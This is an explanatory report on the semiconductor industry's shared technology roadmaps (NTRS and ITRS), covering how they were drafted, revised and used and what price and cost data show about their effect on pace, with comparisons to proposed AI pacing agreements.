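# Shared roadmaps for AI development and the precedent of the semiconductor roadmaps

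## What a technology roadmap is and why AI is compared with chips

A technology roadmap is a published table of technical targets and dates, with the obstacles to each target and the work needed to remove them. Many companies write roadmaps for their own products, but roadmaps that competitors and their suppliers write together are much rarer. The best-known shared roadmaps come from the semiconductor industry, which makes computer chips. Its firms published them between 1992 and 2016, first for the United States (the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or NTRS) and from 1998 for the world (the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS). Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, wrote that he knew of no other high-technology industry in which all the world's major producers jointly decided which manufacturing technology would come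 next and when.

Artificial intelligence has no such document. Whether rival AI developers could keep to a common timetable became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of four competing companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Two months earlier, in July, 1,171 employees of frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not yet exist.

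The chip industry is the obvious precedent for competitors coordinating the timing of a technology, but it is an awkward one because chip firms coordinated in order to go faster. The question is how their roadmaps affected the pace of progress, and whether a shared roadmap for AI would speed progress up, slow it down, make it easier for outsiders to check, or commit the companies more firmly to a race.

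### Why chipmakers needed a common timetable

A chip begins as a disc of silicon called a wafer. In a step called lithography, the manufacturer coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, the resist, and projects light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit. Chemicals then wash away part of the resist, other machines etch the material underneath or deposit new material on it, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. Instruments measure the layers along the way, and test equipment checks the finished chips. Most of these machines and materials come from specialised outside firms.

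To draw thinner lines, a chipmaker needs a better lithography machine, masks accurate enough to match it, a resist that can hold the finer pattern and instruments that can measure the result. A delay in any one of these holds up the rest. Alan Allan of the chipmaker Intel (Allan, in *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*) put the development of production tools 12 to 24 months ahead of the first production, with trial versions earlier still. A supplier therefore has to commit its money well before its customer's factory runs, and it risks being left with unsold products if it finishes two years early or holding up the industry if it finishes two years late. Each firm may therefore find it safest to wait until the others have moved. *Why aren't they locked in waiting games?* takes its title from this problem and presents the ITRS as a set of rules that allowed firms to work together on several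 emerging technologies at once.

A company that does everything itself can set its own timing. *Organizing R&D Consortia for Path Creation and Extension* (Sydow, Windeler and colleagues, 2012) reports that large integrated companies such as IBM worked roughly this way until the 1980s, after which networks of suppliers and joint research ventures increasingly took over the work. Intel could keep up its pace only if other corporations developed the materials and equipment. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) gives this as the reason Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore and his associates promoted "Moore's law" throughout the industry and established the roadmaps.

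Moore's law is the observation, later used as a target, that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Moore described the trend in a trade journal in 1965, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the article's existence helped turn the trend into a goal. Accounts differ on the interval. Allan gives 24 months. In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel, who both took part in the early roadmaps, give a fourfold increase every three years, or a doubling every 18 months. The law no longer holds at its old rate. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, finds that growth is slowing, based on transistor counts for processors up to 2025.

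The industry makes this progress in steps called technology nodes. Each node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named after a length such as 250 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The ITRS defined this length as half the spacing between neighbouring metal lines on the densest product, usually a memory chip. Allan used that definition to place the 90-nanometre node in 2004. Companies often used different numbers when naming their own generations. Each new node shrinks the length to about 0.7 times its previous value, so the same circuit fits into about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

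### Forecast, target and schedule

*Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia 1997), a study of the 1992 chip roadmap done for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, defines a roadmap as a document containing an industry's shared performance targets, the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and a common path for research and development. This definition doesn't specify what the dates in a roadmap mean. A reader can take them as a forecast of what will happen, a target for what ought to happen, or a schedule from which each firm learns when the others will need its part. The chip roadmaps served all three purposes, often within a single table cell.

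Part of the 1992 roadmap, as Spencer and Seidel reproduce it, looked like this:

| Start of production | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (nanometres) | 500 | 350 | 250 | 180 |
| Capacity of a memory chip (bits) | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion |
| Area of a memory chip (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 |
| Cost of processing a wafer ($ per cm²) | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.70 |

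The roadmap's column for 1998 gives 250 nanometres. As a forecast, this was a little wrong, since Flamm reports that the node came into use a year earlier. Spencer and Seidel wrote that roadmaps are "out of date and, by definition, incorrect" as soon as they are written.

The cost row reads more naturally as a target, since no physical law makes processing a square centimetre of silicon ten cents cheaper every three years. The planners treated the figure as a budget and allotted 35 per cent of it to lithography, or about $1.33 per square centimetre for 1998. According to Allan, the high-level figures in the later ITRS also rested partly on the economic strategy of keeping up the historical rate of improvement. They served as a "top-down business incentive" to counter the technical working groups' tendency to be conservative about what they could deliver. For anyone who reads 1998 as a target,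 a node that arrives a year early is a success.

A supplier reads the same column as a schedule. A lithography firm subtracts Allan's 12 to 24 months from 1998 and concludes that its production machine must be ready in 1996 or 1997. Other firms must make their own calculations, because the rows depend on one another. The memory chip was to hold four times as many bits in 1998 as in 1995. Thinner lines would supply a factor of about two and a larger chip a factor of 1.6, or a little over three together. The rest had to come from a more compact memory cell. Meeting this one target therefore required work from lithography firms, from the people who had to produce larger chips without defects, and from circuit designers. The ITRS later made such links explicit. If the committee moved a leading row forward by a year, the rows that depended on it moved too, unless a working group decided otherwise.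 So when 250 nanometres came early, a resist maker that had planned for 1998 could be late even if it met the printed date.

The semiconductor industry used the same roadmap for prediction and guidance. The foreword to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) states that the document "predicts the main trends" over fifteen years and, in the next sentence, offers it as guidance for an industry striving to extend its historical rate of advance. If a node arrives on the date in the roadmap, the committee may have predicted well, or firms may have worked towards the date because it was there. The roadmap affected the pace only in the second case, and the match alone does not show which case occurred.

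### What the terms mean for AI

A roadmap for AI could cover capabilities or safety. A capability roadmap would list what AI systems will be able to do and by when, for example that a system will carry out a month-long research project without help by the end of a given year. A safety roadmap would list protections, tests or safety research results with their dates, for example a reliable way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Both examples are invented. Either kind of roadmap could be one company's announced plan or a shared document.

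A pacing agreement, by contrast, is an agreement among AI developers or states to limit how fast capability advances. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability come into existence in a given jurisdiction. Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier lab Anthropic, does not use the term to mean a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants training and technical progress to continue, but with enough time for companies to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he distinguished pacing from speed limits on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. People often confuse the two, but he lists them as separate principles for legislation.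 The vocabulary is still loose, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, make a more specific proposal, in which companies would shift computing power away from research on capabilities, with a cap of 15 per cent in the version whose effect they estimate.

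A chip roadmap gave firms dates to be ready by, and they were free to be early, whereas a firm that is early under a pacing agreement has breached it. A pacing agreement could still be based on a roadmap. Companies might promise not to run ahead of the dates in a capability roadmap, or not to build systems above a certain level until a particular protection in a safety roadmap works. Either promise would be an addition, because the chip roadmaps contained nothing like it.

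### Four possible effects

A shared roadmap might make progress faster. Suppliers that know when their customers will need a part have less reason to wait, and firms that can see the same list of obstacles may duplicate less of one another's research. Flamm reports that chip firms commonly believed close coordination had accelerated innovation. The people who held this belief also ran the process, so the belief needs to be checked against prices, costs and dates.

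A roadmap might slow progress. The simplest way would be to publish later dates. The chip industry came close to trying this in the mid-2000s. New nodes had been arriving every two years for several years, and Allan describes how the ITRS anticipated a return to three-year intervals. But in 2009 Flamm still saw new nodes arriving regularly every two years, so later dates in a roadmap evidently don't slow an industry by themselves. A roadmap could also slow progress by accident. Garcia describes roadmapping as a way of picking winners and losers among technologies, and if an industry picks badly, all its companies lose time.

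The third possibility is easier verification, which here means someone other than the developer checking whether a declared fact or promise about AI development is true. A shared table requires its authors to agree on units and on when a technology counts as having arrived. In the ITRS, a technology's year of production was the year in which a first company brought it into production, provided a second followed within three months. Production meant that both the manufacturing process and the product had passed qualification. An outsider can test a claim against a rule like that, but testing a company's claim to be "at" a node is much harder when each company defines the node for itself.

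Finally, a shared roadmap might entrench racing. Flamm mentions repeated calls to lengthen the two-year cycle because the cost of each new generation was hurting profits. None had succeeded by the time he wrote because, he argues, a firm cannot easily slow down while there is a decent chance that its rivals will keep the pace and reach the market first. Economists call such situations lock-in, which for roadmaps means that each firm keeps to a pace or technique because it expects the others to do so. A published date could strengthen that expectation, but it could equally weaken the motive to hurry by reassuring a firm that its rivals are no further ahead than the roadmap implies.

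These effects can occur together. A roadmap that entrenched a race would probably also speed it up, and common definitions would help competitors compare their progress as well as help inspectors check a slowdown.

### Where AI may differ

Chipmakers bought their machines and materials from separate firms, and much of the reason for having a roadmap was to coordinate those firms. Garcia's conditions for a successful roadmap include that suppliers, customers, universities and government take part alongside the industry, and that producers and suppliers are not hostile to each other. Frontier labs also buy from outside suppliers, most importantly chips, but they develop much of the rest of what goes into a model themselves.

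Chips and AI may also differ in how they are measured. The spacing of metal lines on a chip is a length, so two laboratories with good microscopes should agree on it. Researchers use tests to measure what an AI system can do, and the score depends on which tasks the tests include.

The two industries also differ in secrecy. The chip industry gave its 1992 roadmap free to anyone in the world who wanted it, whereas Larsen and Dean have to begin their proposal by asking AI companies to disclose how they divide up their computing power. Chip firms largely shared what Spencer and Seidel call "precompetitive" technology, the part that rivals were willing to develop together. The equivalent for a frontier lab would be a list of which methods it will need next and when, which may be what it most wants to keep from its competitors.

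## How the chip industry wrote and used its roadmaps

Chipmakers guarded their methods too. Gordon Moore used to tell people at Intel to "write it on Silicon not on paper", according to *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023) by Gargini, who worked at Intel and later helped to run the roadmaps. Secrecy did not keep competitors away. By 1985 Japanese companies made 92 per cent of the DRAMs (the standard memory chips in computers) sold in the United States, and Intel had left that market. In 1987, three years after Congress relaxed antitrust law for research consortia, 14 American chipmakers and the federal government founded SEMATECH. The companies together put in about $100 million a year, and the government put in about the same.

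SEMATECH's members were supposed to develop manufacturing processes together, but they would not share their best ones. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) describes how the consortium turned in its second year to projects between chipmakers and the American firms that supplied their machines and materials. Gargini remembers the change taking about three years. Chipmakers could cooperate on equipment because they all had to buy it and mostly did not compete to sell it. The roadmaps divided the work in a similar way. They listed what machines and materials would have to do by a given year, and each company worked out in private how to make chips with them.

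### The plans that came first

Roadmapping at SEMATECH began before its funding was settled. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, published in September 1987, still described the consortium as a proposal awaiting a decision by Congress, but about 20 planners from the future member companies had been at work since June. Spencer and Seidel describe an organising meeting in Monterey, California, where the planners chose topics for some 30 workshops, from lithography to robotics. The workshops ended in March 1988 and formed the basis for SEMATECH's first five-year plan.

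The planners were better at identifying needs than at predicting solutions. One workshop concluded that chips with more than two layers of wiring would need a flat surface between the layers, and SEMATECH later concentrated on a polishing technique that provides one. The lithography workshop listed ways to print 350-nanometre features, including X-rays, but did not foresee that the industry would extend its existing ultraviolet technology to that size. The industry decided to do so only in 1994.

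The next plan came from the federal government. Congress had set up a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors in 1988, and in April 1991 the committee's technology group and the White House science office brought nearly 100 people to a workshop in North Carolina. Their goal, MicroTech 2000, was to develop a 120-nanometre manufacturing process by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. The report came out in August 1991. Chip companies generally thought they could go faster but questioned whether it would pay.

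The advisory committee, which was about to disband, asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, to carry out the plan. Moore chaired the association's technology committee, and the group he helped form rewrote the plan. MicroTech 2000 had covered a single generation, whereas the 1992 roadmap, the industry's first national one, covered five. The new roadmap was also slower than the plan it replaced, placing 120 nanometres in 2004 instead of 2000, although the two dates are not strictly comparable because the earlier plan aimed at engineering samples and early production.

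The industry also had political reasons for writing a roadmap. Owen Williams of Motorola, who later chaired the roadmap's coordinating group, explained them in an interview with Nesdore, in *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap*. SEMATECH, the advisory committee and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (through which chipmakers pay for university research) had each told the government that its own programme would save the industry. Chipmakers decided they needed "to speak with one voice".

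### One cycle, from draft to revision

Garcia interviewed four people who had worked on the 1992 roadmap, and she advises future organisers to appoint a steering committee six months before the main workshop. In 1992 the organisers first drafted a table of overall characteristics, with one column for each generation up to 2007, and filled it in by extending historical trends. Eleven working groups, on subjects such as lithography, chip design, packaging and factory systems, then used the table to work out what their field would have to deliver and when.

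The column for 2001 set targets of 180-nanometre features, a one-gigabit memory chip with an area of 500 square millimetres (5 square centimetres), and a processing cost of $3.70 per square centimetre of wafer. Processing the silicon for one such chip would therefore cost 5 × $3.70 = $18.50, before any allowance for defective chips, testing or packaging. The 16-megabit chip in the 1992 column covered 1.32 square centimetres at $4.00 per square centimetre, or $5.28. The 2001 chip would hold 64 times as much memory for three and a half times the processing cost, so the cost per bit would fall to about an eighteenth in nine years, a drop of 28 per cent a year. Chipmakers had been cutting costs by 25 to 30 per cent a year for decades, so meeting the targets would mean continuing at the usual rate.

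The planners then allotted 35 per cent of the $3.70, or about $1.30, to lithography and 25 per cent, or about 93 cents, to the steps that etch the chip and lay down its metal wiring. That left $1.48 for everything else. A 35 per cent share of the 1992 figure would have been $1.40, so the lithography group had to find a way to print lines about a third as wide for ten cents less per square centimetre. If a new lithography machine cost twice as much as the old one, it would have to process roughly twice as much silicon to stay within the budget.

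No group could settle its figures alone. The lithography group, for example, had to consult the wiring and materials groups. Much of this consultation took place in Irving, Texas, in November 1992, when about 200 people met for three days. They alternated between joint and separate sessions to reach agreement, then took the remaining disagreements to an open debate at the end. In the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments called this first edition a "pretty rushed job" compared with later practice.

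The association published the results free of charge in 1993. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the whole exercise at about $1 million a year, while SEMATECH was spending about $200 million. The $1 million may well leave out the time of the experts whom companies and universities lent.

Later editions followed the same procedure with more preparation. Nearly 300 people met in Boulder, Colorado, for the 1994 edition, and the meeting needed only one day because the working groups had already reached agreement internally. For the 1997 edition, the organisers invited 650 people to Austin to criticise the draft, and 330 came. Williams thought the three years since the previous edition had been too long because the technology had moved too fast. According to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a full revision appeared every second year from 1999, with updated tables in between.

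Revision often meant earlier dates, as the successive plans for two feature sizes show:

| Plan | 120 or 130 nanometres | 100 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| MicroTech 2000 (1991) | 2000 | not covered |
| 1992 roadmap | 2004 | 2007 |
| 1994 roadmap | 2004 | 2007 |
| 1997 roadmap | 2003 | 2006 |
| 1999 roadmap | 2002 | 2005 |

A 1998 update had also deleted the 150-nanometre generation, which the 1997 edition had placed in 2001, according to the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA. These changes kept the roadmap close to what factories were doing. They were less helpful to a supplier that had started a long development project in 1994 with a target of 2004, because by 1999 it had two years less to finish.

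The 1999 edition was also the first full edition that the industry wrote internationally. In April 1998 the American association had invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and each region sent delegates from its own working groups to international ones. George Scalise of the association recalled that the organisers considered rotating the leadership every year, as at the United Nations. They decided this would be inefficient, and the Americans stayed in charge despite some initial resistance. The cover of the 2003 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* lists the five regional associations as joint sponsors and carries a standing disclaimer that the roadmap is intended for "technology assessment only", without regard to commercial considerations about individual products or equipment.

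### Targets that nobody knew how to meet

The working groups also judged whether the industry could meet each requirement on time if research continued at its current level. Their tables distinguished between targets that had a solution, targets for which someone was pursuing one, and targets with no known solution, which they marked in red. The trade magazine Solid State Technology gave the example of the DRAM cell, the part of the chip that stores one bit. Nobody knew how to shrink it to the 0.09 square micrometres required by 2003. A square of that area has sides of 300 nanometres, a little over twice the width of the chip's 130-nanometre lines.

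The coordinating group was worried about the amount of red, which marked problems with no known solution, in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997). It thought the industry had become more "idea limited" than at the time of earlier editions. One of seven pressing measurement problems already had no known solution in 1997, and six would have none at 70 nanometres. Two years later, the red boxes were so close together around the 70-nanometre devices planned for 2008 that Solid State Technology's *Executive Millennium Report* (2000) compared them to a red brick wall.

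When the roadmap committees knew of no way to reach a target, they usually kept its date and used the red mark to ask for ideas, whereas a forecaster would have had reason to postpone it. They could do this because the red boxes mostly lay several generations ahead, and a different kind of research was supposed to deal with each generation. Kyu describes how the 1994 edition divided the work, which it compared to a journey that starts on paved roads and ends where there are no trails. Companies would pay for the next two generations themselves. Industry, universities and government would share the research for the third and fourth, and the fifth would depend mainly on universities, government laboratories and consortia.

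In lithography, the roadmap therefore included more options for later generations of chips. In 1997 factories were already producing 250-nanometre chips, and companies had chosen their methods for 180. For 130 nanometres, researchers were still testing whether several methods worked. For 100 nanometres and below, the candidates included extreme ultraviolet light, X-rays, electron beams and ion beams, and the roadmap said that every possible approach should be regarded as "on the Roadmap".

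Williams complained that people who only glanced at the roadmap thought it contained all the solutions and asked why anyone should fund new research. Funding agencies, he said, often treated the listed candidates as the only ones worth supporting. To try to prevent this, the 1997 edition put more emphasis on numerical requirements, which readers were less likely to mistake for recommended techniques. Williams insisted that the roadmap was not meant to pick winners, although Garcia had described roadmapping as a way of doing that. The intention may not have mattered much if fun‌ders used the roadmap to pick winners anyway.

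### How suppliers used the roadmap

Equipment makers used the roadmap as a list of specifications. In 2000 Solid State Technology asked their executives how they would meet the 1999 targets, and some answered figure by figure. A manager at FSI, which made machines for coating wafers with resist, said that processing the resist could add no more than 6 nanometres of variation to the width of a line by 2002, and no more than 4 by 2005. In tests his company had kept the variation across a wafer below 3.5 nanometres. The president of the resist maker Shipley knew what performance chipmakers would want but not which machine they would buy. The industry had not agreed on what would follow lithography with 193-nanometre light, so his company had to develop resists for several possible successors at once.

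The change to larger wafers tested the system on a much bigger scale. The 1992 roadmap left the wafer diameter for later generations open, at anything from 200 to 400 millimetres. The 1994 roadmap set it at 300 millimetres for the 180- and 130-nanometre generations, which were expected in 2001 and 2004. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Transition to 300-mm wafers* gives cheaper chips as the main reason for the change. Chipmakers wanted the machines for the larger wafers to match the speed and price of the old machines. In *The I300I/J300 Joint Guidance Agreement*, Myers (1997), the president of the suppliers' trade association, expected the change to cut the cost of making chips by up to 20 to 30 per cent and put the cost to the association's members at more than $14 billion.

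Single chipmakers had led earlier changes of wafer size, Intel to 150 millimetres and IBM to 200. The leader bought or made the test wafers, subsidised the development of new machines and guaranteed to buy them. Representatives of both companies told Ham and colleagues that leading had cost more than it was worth. Intel's first 150-millimetre factory, for example, took two years longer than expected to reach full production. Developing 300-millimetre machines would cost roughly ten times as much as the previous change, and no company volunteered to lead.

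Two consortia took over instead. Thirteen companies from the United States, Europe, Korea and Taiwan formed the International 300mm Initiative (I300I) in 1995 as a subsidiary of SEMATECH. Ten Japanese companies founded a counterpart, Selete, in 1996. Between them the members made most of the world's chips, so they could tell suppliers what to build. Chipmakers had used ten different systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers between machines. Because much of the equipment was incompatible, they had to develop custom interfaces or limit their choice of suppliers. The consortia agreed to accept only two systems for 300-millimetre wafers. *300 mm Moves into the Next Century*, by three I300I staff members, Bakashi, Youngson and Goodall (1999), reports that the I300I published nearly 1,000 pages of such guidelines.

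Selete spent about $56 million a year buying the expensive test wafers and helping to improve the machines in its own laboratory, whereas the I300I spent about $24 million a year, mostly on testing machines that suppliers had developed at their own expense. About nine-tenths of the I300I's technical staff were engineers on loan from member companies, an arrangement it adopted from SEMATECH so that the engineers would take what they learned back to their employers.

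In October 1997 Myers had heard of at least seven pilot lines due to run by late 1998. When Ham and colleagues wrote in 1998, there were none, and the expected date for high-volume production had slipped from 2000 to 2002. A new Texas Instruments factory stood empty because some of the machines it needed did not exist yet. A slump in the chip market had begun in 1997 and the Asian financial crisis made it worse, so companies with idle factories saw little reason to equip new ones.

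The other cause of the delay was progress elsewhere on the roadmap. Features shrank faster than expected, so more chips fitted on each 200-millimetre wafer and the larger wafers became less urgent. The faster pace also made some of the new machines obsolete before anyone bought them. The I300I began its tests at 250 nanometres and moved to 180 in 1998. A year later it was clear that some of the new factories would open at 130, and Bakashi and colleagues concluded that suppliers would have to offer different machines from those they had demonstrated.

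The suppliers that had followed the timetable most closely suffered most. They had spent $25 million or more on each machine and could expect few sales before 2002, while suppliers that had ignored the schedule had avoided that expense. *300mm Semiconductor Wafers get a reprieve* (July 1998) reports that the suppliers that had followed it were by then so angry that chip executives went to the suppliers' annual trade show to make peace. Ham and colleagues concluded from the affair that a shared roadmap may increase an industry's risk, because it leads many firms to make the same bet at the same time.

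They were writing at the low point, and the roadmap fared better than they could have known. Mass production moved to 300-millimetre wafers in the early 2000s, close to the dates in the 1994 edition, though the consortia's more ambitious timetable failed. The common standards also lasted, since the museum records that 300 millimetres became the world standard. But the chipmakers had never promised to buy anything, so they were free to wait when conditions changed. A supplier that relied on the shared date carried most of the risk that its customers would change their minds.

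### Governments and universities

The roadmap gave public funders a list of what the industry wanted. According to Spencer and Seidel, the US government used it to help set priorities for its semiconductor research. SEMATECH, which got half its budget from the Defense Department until 1996, reorganised its programmes to match the roadmap's headings. The 1992 edition reported that the industry spent too little on chip design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and in 1993 SEMATECH's board ordered new programmes in the neglected areas.

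Universities valued the roadmap mainly for its long horizon. Williams said that researchers had previously been guessing what a technology would need to achieve in ten years, and often did not know that theirs would fall short. By 1997 the Semiconductor Research Corporation had aligned its programmes with the roadmap too. The industry association, working with the equipment suppliers and the Defense Department, had also created university research centres to work on the problems expected after 2000.

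The roadmap did not specify who would do the work or who would pay for it. Williams deliberately kept the working groups out of funding politics so that their advice would remain technical, and a separate committee of the association handled its implementation. In Kyu's view, these roadmaps differed in two big ways from the ones companies write for themselves. They had no plan for carrying out the research, and they left out markets.

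As transistors shrank, so did the layer of insulation inside them, and by about 2005 it would have become too thin to work, so the industry needed a new transistor. Gargini, who was one of the leaders of the roadmap effort and has reason to think well of it, credits the international roadmap with finally mobilising the resources to deal with this. In 2001 the US government put more than $400 million into nanotechnology research, and other governments soon followed with similar sums. But researchers had proposed some of the eventual solutions long before anyone needed them, and SEMATECH declined to build the prototypes. IMEC, a Belgian research centre, built them, and the new designs went into production between 2003 and 2011. Even by Gargini's account, the roadmap helped to focus attention and money on the problem, but the solution came from institutions that the people who wrote it did not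 control.

### The end of the ITRS

The last edition of the ITRS is dated 2015 and was published in 2016. The conditions that had made the roadmap useful had been disappearing for years, and no single event ended the series.

One was a large group of companies with the same need. In the 1990s a fully equipped factory cost $600 million to $800 million, and Gargini notes that a chipmaker with annual revenue of about $1 billion could afford one by spreading the cost over five or six years. The move to 300-millimetre wafers raised the cost to more than $2 billion. Many companies stopped building factories and paid foundries to manufacture the chips they designed. By 2015, according to Kyu, a new plant cost $14 billion. Only a handful of manufacturers remained at the leading edge, so a supplier could ask each one what it wanted and had less need for a public table.

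The physics had also become less predictable. Kyu points out that a fifteen-year table of requirements was possible only because of a scaling rule that Robert Dennard of IBM had published in 1974. The rule predicts how a transistor's speed, voltage and power consumption will change if all its dimensions shrink by the same factor. A committee could therefore choose a feature size for a given year and calculate most of the other entries. Once the insulating layer could get no thinner, manufacturers had to change the materials and then the shape of the transistor. Chips continued to improve, but a committee could no longer use the rule to calculate each column of the table from the one before.

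Finally, customers had begun to want things other than smaller features. In the late 2000s, companies such as Apple and Qualcomm found that they could build successful products with whatever technology the foundries had available, even if it was not the latest. Heat and power consumption limited the performance of conventional processors, and Gargini credits graphics processors with bringing performance back to its historical trend. Designers also gained by stacking chips or placing several in one package. A roadmap organised around the smallest feature on a memory chip offered little guidance on these developments.

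The successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), began with a report in 2017 under the engineering society IEEE. It still looks 15 years ahead, but its working groups focus more on what complete systems will need and less on transistor dimensions. The membership has also changed. In 2023 its international committee had members from Europe, Japan and the United States, but none from Taiwan or South Korea, where two of the few companies that still make the most advanced chips are based.

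## What price and cost data say about the roadmaps' effect on speed

Chipmakers wrote shared roadmaps for 24 years, so they presumably found them useful. It is harder to tell whether the roadmaps made chips improve faster. Economists have mostly looked at prices, which fell much faster in the late 1990s than before, a few years after the first roadmap appeared.

Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, makes the fullest case for a connection. In 1992, under a new chief executive, William Spencer, SEMATECH adopted a strategy with the stated aim of cutting the gap between nodes from three years to two. Flamm regards the roadmap as a crucial part of that strategy. He had some personal interest in this account, since he was one of the officials behind the later policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

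The pace did change. The 1994 roadmap still spaced the nodes three years apart, but the 250-nanometre node arrived a year ahead of it, and the 1997 roadmap then allowed only two years for the next one, at 180 nanometres. Prices changed as well. Economists use quality-adjusted prices, which measure what a buyer pays for a given amount of performance. If this year's chip costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, its quality-adjusted price has halved. Flamm's figures for several kinds of chip and component, rounded here, include these:

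| Change in quality-adjusted price (per cent a year) | 1991–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40 | −62 |
| DRAMs | −8 | −53 |
| Power transistors | −1 | −10 |
| Thyristors and rectifiers (which switch and convert electric power) | −1 | −13 |
| Optoelectronics | +3 | −10 |
| Digital bipolar chips (an older kind of logic chip) | +5 | −4 |

With prices falling 62 per cent a year, computing power that cost $100 in 1995 cost about $2 in 1999. At the earlier rate of decline, it would have cost about $13.

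### What a shorter cycle does to costs

Some of this fall would follow from the faster nodes alone. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, worked out how much, starting from a simple identity:

cost per component = cost of processing a square centimetre × area of the chip ÷ number of components on the chip

Each new node halves the area that a component needs. A new generation of memory chip traditionally held four times as many components, so it had to be twice as large. If processing a square centimetre costs the same as before, the new chip costs twice as much to make, and the cost per component halves. If this happens every three years, it falls by 21 per cent a year (0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.79), compared with 29 per cent if it happens every two years (0.5^(1/2) ≈ 0.71).

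Memory designers did better than this, because they also found ways to pack components more tightly. Their chips grew by a factor of about 1.4 per generation instead of 2, so the cost of a component fell to 1.4 ÷ 4 = 0.35 of its previous value:

| Yearly fall in cost per component | Node every three years | Node every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller features only | 21% | 29% |
| Smaller features and tighter designs | 30% | 41% |

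The 41 per cent figure depends on designers speeding up along with the factories. The whole table also depends on a constant processing cost per square centimetre. Flamm cites an estimate that this cost rose by 5.5 per cent a year between 1983 and 1998, but argues that falling defect rates roughly offset the increase. If they had offset none of it, the 29 per cent figure would fall to about 25 per cent.

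The model fits the period before the speed-up well. DRAM and microprocessor prices both fell by roughly 30 per cent a year from 1974 to 1995, as the model predicts for tighter designs on a three-year cycle. The DRAM match is weaker evidence, since Flamm took the factor of 1.4 from DRAMs. The model fits the late 1990s badly. It predicts a fall of 41 per cent a year, but both prices fell by more than 60 per cent a year by Flamm's measure. Costs seem to have stayed closer to the model than prices did. Intel's cost of producing a transistor on its most advanced processors fell by about 35 per cent a year between 1995 and 2005.

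So a large part of the price fall had some other cause. In 2004 Flamm suggested swings in demand, stronger competition, shorter product lives and the move of some products to newer manufacturing processes. He thought all of these would be temporary and expected the yearly price fall to settle above 40 per cent.

### How much the faster cycle contributed

In his 2009 study, Flamm estimated that about half of the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s came from cheaper manufacturing, and the other half from better chip design and all other factors. He attributed "perhaps one-sixth to one-third" of the manufacturing half to the change from three-year to two-year nodes, which is about 8 to 17 per cent of the whole fall. The one-third figure agrees with his cost model, in which costs halve three times in six years on a two-year cycle but twice on a three-year cycle, so the faster cycle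 accounts for one of the three halvings.

Even a share of 8 to 17 per cent matters over several years, because price falls compound. If one applies those shares on a logarithmic scale, so that successive falls add up, microprocessor prices would have fallen by 55 to 59 per cent a year without the faster cycle, instead of 62. Computing power that cost $100 in 1995 would then have cost $3 or $4 in 1999, not $2. By the same arithmetic, the faster cycle accounts for 18 to 36 per cent of the acceleration in price falls between 1991–95 and 1995–99.

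Flamm considers his own estimate too low. It includes only the falling cost of a transistor, but smaller features also make chips faster because electrons travel shorter distances. Cheap transistors also encourage designers to try things that were once too expensive, and under his method the results count as part of design's contribution.

He also thought that manufacturing had become more important since the 1990s and accounted for most of the continuing fall in microprocessor prices. He concluded that coordination through the roadmap had probably become more important too. That doesn't quite follow, since manufacturing's share grew largely because limits on heat and power had slowed the gains from design after 2003. New nodes still arrived every two years, no faster than in the late 1990s.

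### Whether the roadmap caused the faster cycle

All of these figures describe the effect of the faster cycle. To credit that effect to the roadmap, we would have to show that the cycle would have stayed at three years without it.

The roadmap's published dates cannot have directly set the industry's pace, because companies moved faster than the dates. The 1994 edition listed a three-year cycle between generations while companies were moving to two. The 1999 edition showed a return to a longer cycle, but the industry ignored it and introduced 130 nanometres in 2001, two years after 180. At a National Academies symposium, the economist Dale Jorgenson asked why the roadmap had underestimated the pace. Doering, who represented the United States on the international roadmap committee, replied that the two-year cycle had been "purely competitive". He said the roadmap might have given it some impetus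 by putting "a stake in the ground" for companies to try to pass. He also thought two years was about the shortest time in which the industry could complete the research for a generation, so competition may have pushed companies to that limit.

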